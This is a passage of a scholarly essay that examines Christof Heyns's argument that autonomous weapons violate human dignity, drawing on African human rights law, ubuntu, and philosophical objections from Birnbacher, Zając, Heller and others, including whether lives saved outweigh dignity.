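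Heyns uses the phrase to argue that some ways of killing are worse than others, whereas the Commission uses it in these paragraphs to say that states owe people more than not killing them. The two ideas are compatible, since both assume that life has value beyond survival, but a duty to run clinics does not imply a duty to keep humans in charge of targeting. The Commission comes closer to Heyns's argument in paragraph 22, where it says that states which still have the death penalty must move towards abolition to secure the rights to life and to dignity. So it does sometimes treat killing by the state as a question of dignity, although that paragraph is about prisoners, not fighters.

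Paragraph 35 deals with weapons, and Heyns mistakenly cites its sentence on human control as paragraph 32. In that sentence, the Commission says that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". This is close to the rule Heyns wanted, and the Commission makes no exception for machines that would save lives. But it does not mention dignity here or give any other reason for the requirement. In the preceding sentence, it says that armies should consider new weapons technologies only if these strengthen the protection of the right to life of those affected. A supporter of highly accurate autonomous weapons could quote that sentence to defend them.

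Heyns could have found more support in paragraph 34, which he doesn't use. There the Commission says that when soldiers may lawfully kill a fighter but could capture them instead, and military necessity does not require a killing, capture best respects the right to life. This is something like Heyns's second barrier, because it would have the attacker consider whether a lawful killing is needed. It doesn't settle whether the attacker has to be human.

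### Heyns's own part in the comment

Heyns helped to write the comment that he later cited. In its preface, the Commission thanks the working group and outside experts, "in particular" Professor Christof Heyns. Drafting began after a decision in July 2014, and the Commission adopted the comment in November 2015. Heyns had already told the CCW in April 2015 that the right to life is a right to a dignified life. The comment is therefore not wholly independent support for the view in his article.

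The comment still has some authority despite Heyns's involvement. Expert bodies often rely on outside drafters, and the commissioners were free to reject what he offered them. The sentence they adopted on human control is clear and has the same standing whoever drafted it, though that standing is modest, since the Commission writes in paragraph 1 that the comment "does not put in place new standards". But Heyns's involvement makes the wording weaker evidence of a shared African view. The link between a dignified life and death by algorithm appears in his speeches and articles but not in the comment, although he was well placed to influence it.

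### The best legal case for Heyns

A defender of Heyns does not need a precedent that matches his case exactly. The Charter makes dignity a right in its own article and grants it to "every individual", which includes soldiers. People can complain to the Commission when a state violates this right. The right still applies when the state may lawfully take a life. Even where the law allows an execution, for instance, the executioner may not torture the prisoner first.

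Paragraph 12 of the General Comment could take this further, because the Commission says there that a death is arbitrary if it results from a violation of the Charter's procedural or substantive safeguards. Respect for dignity is presumably one of them. If selection by a machine violates Article 5, the resulting death would then also violate the right to life, and the two halves of Heyns's argument would be connected in law as well as in wording. The obstacle is paragraph 32, in which the Commission refers to IHL to decide which killings in hostilities are arbitrary but does not explain what happens when an attack complies with IHL and violates another article of the Charter.

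Even on the reading most favourable to Heyns, African law establishes only what would follow if machine killing were degrading. Whether it is degrading depends on the moral claims about objects, mercy and agency, which philosophers dispute.

### Ubuntu

Heyns subtitled his article "an African perspective", but he mentions ubuntu, the best-known African idea about human dignity, only in a footnote. There he cites a longer discussion by Thompson Chengeta, a Pretoria-trained lawyer who was his research assistant on the article. In *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* (2016), Chengeta explains that the word joins the Nguni root for "person" to a prefix that forms abstract nouns, and means roughly "humanity". The Shona equivalent is *hunhu*. The central idea of ubuntu, "I am because we are", is that people become human through one another.

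Chengeta traces ubuntu as a political philosophy to Zimbabwe's struggle for independence. In the 1970s some people used the word for a humanism that they believed only black people had. A wider meaning had taken hold by 1980, when J. W. T. Samkange published a book on ubuntu as a basis for government. One of his principles was that people affirm their own humanity by recognising the humanity of others. South Africa's interim constitution later stated a need for ubuntu "but not for victimization", and a South African court cited ubuntu in a hate speech case as a reason to place equal value on every person.

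Chengeta concludes from this that nobody may treat even an enemy as vermin to be killed with a "mechanised pesticide", and that giving robots the power over life and death is inconsistent with ubuntu. This adds to Heyns's claim about objects. If human worth depends on people recognising one another, it matters whether both sides are people, because a machine can't take part in that relationship. Heyns comes close to this point when he cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that force in war must remain a relation between persons, but he does not develop it through ubuntu.

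Ubuntu could also be used to argue against a ban, though. Another of Samkange's principles is that anyone who must choose between wealth and another person's life should choose the life. Samkange was not writing about weapons, but someone defending autonomous weapons that spare civilians could appeal to the same concern for preserving life. Chengeta also equates ubuntu with the principle of humanity in international law and finds similar restraints in ancient India and China. These parallels make the idea easier for other countries to accept, but they also mean that a distinctly African argument adds less.

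### Domination

Heyns's other appeal to African interests, which he makes in only a short paragraph, is about power. He thinks a battle between robots and mortal people raises a special concern about dignity, and that the concern is greater when developed countries use the robots against developing ones. He therefore urges Africa to help shape the international debate.

Writing in the *Midlands State University Law Review*, Chengeta and Manyatera (2026) draw on African law to make a different argument. They start from freedom from violence, domination and discrimination, which they call "African freedom ethics", and cite Article 19 of the African Charter, under which nothing can justify the domination of one people by another. They challenge several powerful states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, which insist that only IHL should determine whether autonomous weapons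 are acceptable. They accept that African customs contain many of the same rules as IHL, but object that others decided when it applies and what it leaves out, such as whether a weapon makes it easier for one state to attack another. Twelve European countries negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and few African nations took part in the 1949 conference.

This is a good reason to consider human rights and the law on starting wars alongside IHL, but a weaker reason to single out full autonomy, since a powerful state can also dominate a weaker one with piloted aircraft or remote-controlled drones. The technology also may not stay with rich states. Dersso (2025) pointed out in a submission to the UN on military AI, *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point*, that an Islamic State group in West Africa was already using armed drones.

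### African positions since the article

In a 2018 statement on autonomous weapons, the African Group of states told the CCW's experts that dignity and humanity are "the parents of all human rights" and should govern human inventions. The group called giving up control to machines "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". This statement is better evidence of a shared African position than the General Comment, because governments were speaking about these weapons and gave dignity as a reason for their position.

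The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), known as Resolution 473, quotes the African Group's statement and recalls the sentence on human control from paragraph 35. The Commission also asked lawmakers to consider African values such as ubuntu. It appealed to states to keep all AI with far-reaching consequences for people, not only weapons, under meaningful human control. Heyns had ended his article with a similar proposal. The Commission called meaningful human control an "emerging norm" that "should be codified as a human rights principle", which suggests that it did not think the law already contained such a general rule.

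In April 2024 West African states meeting in Freetown, Sierra Leone, issued a communiqué in favour of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A draft of the study that Resolution 473 had called for came later. Commissioners Solomon Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo led the work, and the Commission invited comments on the draft, according to *Have your say* by the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria. The draft cites Heyns and Chengeta on whether it is appropriate to entrust machines with power over life and death. It rules out algorithmic decisions on lethal force in policing "without exception", but on war it warns that autonomous weapons may be unable to comply with IHL and may leave nobody accountable.

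The draft discusses autonomous weapons in its chapter on the right to life. Its chapter on dignity covers bias, poverty and access to services but does not mention the weapons. Dersso's submission to the UN also gives dignity only a small role. It relies mainly on the rights to peace and development, on accountability, and on Africa's control of the minerals that military AI requires. Dersso lists human control as a responsibility but does not ask for a ban on weapons that lack it. He thanks Chengeta for advising on the wider study, so he probably knew the argument from dignity.

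## Objections to the dignity argument and the replies

Several philosophers and lawyers deny that killing by machine is degrading, or think it is no more degrading than much of the killing soldiers already do. Some of them still want a ban for other reasons.

### Is death by machine a distinct wrong?

Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, asks whether infantrymen killed by machine-gun fire in the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers killed by an autonomous machine gun would. He thinks war damages dignity however people fight it, because it deliberately sacrifices lives for military objectives. He also worries that autonomy could change how soldiers relate to their weapons, but he would assess autonomous weapons one at a time rather than ban them all.

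The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects to loose use of the word "dignity". In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), he accepts that the content of dignity can grow as new threats appear, but he wants to limit the claims people base on it. As the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Birnbacher holds that dignity belongs to individuals, not to the human species, and that it implies a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated. On his view, an act can therefore be wrong without offending anyone's dignity.

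Birnbacher thinks autonomous weapons could offend the dignity of civilians by terrifying them, since the weapons are unpredictable and usually only one side has them. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. He leaves soldiers out of this argument because they know what war involves. Maciej Zając, a philosopher who otherwise builds on Birnbacher's work, rejects this exclusion. He points out in *No Right To Mercy* (2020) that the law protects soldiers from treachery and needless suffering even though the enemy may kill them. Heyns's argument depends on including soldiers, because it is largely about people whom the enemy may lawfully kill.

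Zając also thinks people cannot sensibly say that their dignity was violated but none of their rights were. Heyns can answer that Article 5 of the African Charter makes dignity a right in itself, but he still has to say what an autonomous weapon did to the victim that a human attacker would not have done.

In *Autonomous weapons systems*, a post on an ICRC blog, Ariadna Pop (2018), a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, looked for that difference in two standard accounts of dignity. In the first, dignity is a value that comes from our ability to choose for ourselves. Pop objects that every lethal weapon destroys this ability. In the second, dignity is a high rank that all humans share, so being killed by something of lower rank is an insult. This account fits autonomous weapons better, but Pop thinks it implies that a virus or an animal violates the dignity of anyone it kills.

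The virus is a weak counterexample because nobody sends it. People who deploy an autonomous weapon have chosen to let something with no understanding of human life select who dies, and Heyns could say that the insult lies in that choice. But a commander who shells a district without caring who is there seems to insult its residents just as much. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn describes this as a general difficulty for supporters of a ban, who have struggled to agree on an objectionable property that all autonomous weapons have and nothing else does. Lack of emotion is one candidate, but Lim (2019) argues that the capacity for emotion can't be the morally relevant difference between people and these machines. Closer To Truth's *Non-Conscious on Conscious Violence* makes the more modest claim that sending non-conscious machines to attack conscious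 beings undermines norms we care about without necessarily violating anyone's dignity.

Sharkey agrees with Heyns that autonomous weapons can offend dignity. She uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. She finds that the weapons would damage at least four of them, including living a life of normal length and developing emotionally without constant fear. But other weapons damage these capabilities too, so she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

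Yuval Shany, who served on the Human Rights Committee with Heyns, and Yahli Shereshevsky offer a better candidate for what is distinctive about autonomous weapons. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. In *Programmed to Obey*, a defence of human control, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) regard this freedom to hold back as part of human dignity, and they object that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows. They cite Heyns's article and, like him, would still object even if machines followed the law better than soldiers do.

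This freedom belongs to the attacker, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who or what made the decision. That helps with a problem that *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) raises, that violations of dignity by these weapons would often be invisible in practice. But the officer who switches on an autonomous weapon was also free not to. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument therefore works only if the freedom lasts until close to the moment of killing, but a crew that fires a long-range missile loses it at launch too.

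### Do fighters have a right to mercy?

Zając doubts that sparing enemy soldiers is usually a good thing. His example is the Union general Ulysses Grant, who saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge near the end of the American Civil War. Grant did not use his artillery on them because he didn't have the heart to, and he expected to capture them soon anyway. Over the following week, these troops fought his men in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant at least understood the wider military situation and had the authority to put his soldiers at risk. An ordinary private who spares a dangerous enemy may get comrades killed without having that understanding or authority.

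From this, Zając concludes that mercy by low-ranking soldiers probably does more harm than good when their side is fighting for a just cause. If the cause is unjust, he thinks they shouldn't be fighting at all. But soldiers do fight for unjust causes, including Franz Stigler, the pilot in Heyns's example, who spared an Allied crew while fighting for Nazi Germany. If both sides replaced their soldiers with machines, acts like Stigler's would disappear as well.

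Zając makes an exception for child soldiers and for people forced to fight under threat of death. He cites the American writer Paul Scharre, whose army unit was watching a village in a Taliban area when a child of about six came to spot for the enemy. The soldiers never seriously considered killing the child, although sparing the child put them in danger. Zając thinks programmers could give machines stricter rules in places where child soldiers are likely, and that armies could capture more of them if no soldiers' lives were at risk. This would help only those victims whom the programmers had foreseen.

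Zając may be right that fighters have no right to mercy. Saxton similarly regards mercy as praiseworthy but not always required. Shany and Shereshevsky can accept this because they defend the soldier's freedom to show mercy, not the enemy's right to receive it. The objection is a bigger problem for Heyns's claim that the target loses the hope of mercy, since losing a hope does not obviously violate a right.

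### Are human soldiers what the argument takes them to be?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that opponents of these weapons imagine an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never gives in to fear or anger. Decades of psychological research have shown that real people are different, especially in danger. Heller thinks it is only a matter of time before machines comply with international humanitarian law better than soldiers ever have.

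Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic answered Heller in a symposium on his article. They know of no critic whose case depends on soldiers being mostly good. They argue that fallible people made IHL for fallible people, and that a machine doesn't understand what a violent death means. Heyns didn't idealise soldiers, since he called human compliance with IHL "appallingly low". Heller's evidence therefore does little to weaken Heyns's claim that a machine treats its target as an object.

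The evidence is more of a problem for Heyns's claim that human judgement is a second barrier to killing, after legality. Heller argues that compassion comes with prejudice and other harmful emotions, and that sparing someone can lead to more suffering later.

Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. Heller had cited one company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, and another's promotional video, which claimed nearly 95% certainty for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure measures how a weapon would perform in battle. But Schwarz and Renic's evidence about the weaknesses of computer vision dates from 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since.

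Heller takes a more modest position in his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). His test is whether a weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do in a particular kind of combat, and the state that wants to use the weapon has to show that it does. He thinks machines may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. He complains that Schwarz and Renic don't say whether they would accept a machine that passed. The legal scholar Marta Bo, who also took part in the symposium, doubts that anyone can make the comparison without better data on human errors. She adds that armies mostly combine people with machines instead of choosing between them.

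Schwarz and Renic cite the American targeting programme Project Maven as an example of such a combination. They report that a person using it may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. This counts against Heller's optimism about military AI, but it is also awkward for Heyns, because someone working at that speed can give very little thought to the value of each life. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, had argued that systematic killing encourages people to devalue their targets and weakens the moral agency of everyone involved. That supports Heyns's concern about the people on whose behalf machines kill, but it is also a reason to object to some killing that humans control.

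### Do saved lives outweigh dignity?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin defends autonomous weapons, under certain circumstances, because they could save civilians. Machines don't kill out of fear, fatigue or revenge. Heyns took this case seriously and considered a stronger version. Human rights law already pushes police forces towards less lethal weapons. Someone could therefore argue that it requires armies to use autonomous weapons if these kill fewer people by mistake, and that a ban would then go against human rights.

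Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, and every attack that goes wrong kills one person whom IHL protects. Under human control, 10% of the attacks go wrong and 100 people die wrongfully, compared with 5% and 50 people under full autonomy. Arkin and Heller would see sparing 50 people as a strong reason to use the machines, and would say that anyone who wants a ban has to explain why those people should die. Heyns would reply that another 50 people still die wrongfully, perhaps with nobody accountable, and that no human decided on the deaths of the lawful targets either. A speaker in an interview published by the Global Campus of Human Rights raises the same problem, asking what happens about accountability for the computers' mistakes if people make mistakes 40% of the time and computers 10%.

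Heyns's ban could lead to fewer than 50 additional deaths, because he would allow autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. If such a weapon went wrong in 6% of attacks, the ban would lead to 10 additional deaths. Heller would point out that people sometimes distrust machines that are right, so a supervisor might overrule good decisions and raise the error rate again. Nobody can work out how many more people would die under the ban without knowing how well people and machines perform together.

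Heyns answers the argument that autonomous weapons could save lives partly by analogy with torture. Torture remains forbidden even if it would save lives in a particular case, and he thinks the same should hold for giving machines power over life and death. But torture is wrong whoever does it, whereas a soldier could lawfully kill the same enemy fighter as the machine, with the same missile. The analogy works only if killing by machine is already a grave wrong, which Birnbacher, Pop and Zając dispute. Heyns also distrusts the "ticking bomb" scenario, in which torturing one person would prevent an explosion, because it asks people to judge a hypothetical emergency in the abstract. But an army that had halved its wrongful killings over thousands of attacks by using autonomous weapons could cite its record instead of a hypothetical case.

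His other analogy is with mass surveillance, which might expose terrorist plots but which we reject beyond a certain point because we value privacy. This is closer to the situation of civilians in a war zone, who would be safer with accurate machines but, in Heyns's view, would also lose dignity. But states may limit privacy for good enough reasons, so the analogy suggests that full autonomy could be acceptable if it saved enough people.

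Heyns also argues that full autonomy threatens several rights of several groups, including the dignity of the people in whose name the army fights, so the choice is not simply between civilians' lives and the dignity of the people targeted. He is right that the example leaves these rights out, but listing them doesn't show how much weight they should have. If machines make fewer mistakes than people, the mistakes that remain are not a reason to prefer people.

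Heyns's final answer is that if the right to life is a right to a dignified life, it makes little sense to say that saving lives outweighs dignity. This doesn't resolve the case of the 50 people, because a civilian killed by a tired gunner loses a dignified life along with a biological one. To defend the ban, Heyns would have to show that the loss of dignity to everyone else is serious enough to justify those deaths. He would then be ranking life against dignity again, which he had hoped to avoid by joining the two rights.

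Whether his answer also holds for 500 or 5,000 people depends on why the number is larger. If the army carries out 10,000 or 100,000 attacks with the same error rates, full autonomy spares 500 or 5,000 people, but machines also decide on ten or a hundred times as many deaths. Someone who agreed with Heyns about the first 1,000 attacks has no new reason to change their mind. If there are still only 1,000 attacks, but each one that goes wrong kills ten or a hundred people, full autonomy again spares 500 or 5,000, and the number of attacks without a human decision stays the same.

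Heyns's position is much harder to defend in this second version. He describes the choice as "a judgement call about all the costs and benefits", so saving enough lives must eventually outweigh the loss of dignity. He doesn't say how many would be enough. If he instead treats the ban as absolute, like the ban on torture, he has to accept 5,000 avoidable deaths. Zając thinks that people committed to the value of every human life must at least try to develop weapons that would prevent such deaths.

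A better reply for Heyns may be that the example keeps the number of attacks fixed. He feared that people would have less reason to prevent wars if machines did the killing, and Sharkey reports similar worries among other critics. If full autonomy led the army to carry out 2,000 attacks instead of 1,000, a 5% error rate would produce 100 wrongful deaths, as many as under human control. This could justify a ban, but the argument is about consequences and doesn't depend on dignity.

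### Public reactions and the grounds for a ban

Heyns thought the strength of people's intuitive reactions to "killer robots" should be taken into account, because law protects deep psychological concerns and is not only a matter of logic. He also cited psychological experiments as a sign that an atrocity caused by an algorithm would provoke a stronger outcry than one caused by people.

People who react this way may object to a machine deciding who dies, or they may simply expect it to kill the wrong person, as machines do in many films. A survey experiment can separate these explanations by describing the same attack to everyone and telling a randomly chosen group that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. If most of the opposition disappears in that group, people were mainly worried about accuracy. If it remains, Heyns has better evidence that they share his objection,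 though a widely shared objection can still be mistaken.

Pop complains that people use "dignity" to end discussions, while Sharkey sees some value in it as a rallying cry. When scientists threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over its weapons research, its president promised to do nothing "counter to human dignity". Sharkey points out that nobody could tell from this promise what research the university would give up. The dignity argument also may not appeal to everyone. The Strategy Bridge notes that China's written submissions to the UN experts included essentially all the objections in an ICRC report except the one about dignity.

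In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer nevertheless argue for putting dignity first. They argue that a campaign based on distinction is vulnerable to "technological fixes", since the objection no longer applies if machines learn to tell civilians from soldiers. Such a campaign also suggests that using the weapons against soldiers is acceptable as long as civilians are not harmed. A principle that only humans may make life-and-death decisions has neither weakness.

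Sharkey takes the opposite approach. She thinks the most convincing reason for a ban is that machines can't understand human situations, and she doubts that this will change. Improvements in the technology weaken her argument but not Rosert and Sauer's. Theirs, however, still depends on the disputed claim that killing by machine is a distinct wrong.

Human Rights Watch argued in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that most of the risks from autonomous weapons infringe on obligations and principles of human rights law. It considered policing as well as war. The argument that autonomous weapons could save lives is a weaker objection to a ban on police use, because police officers may not target people by status.
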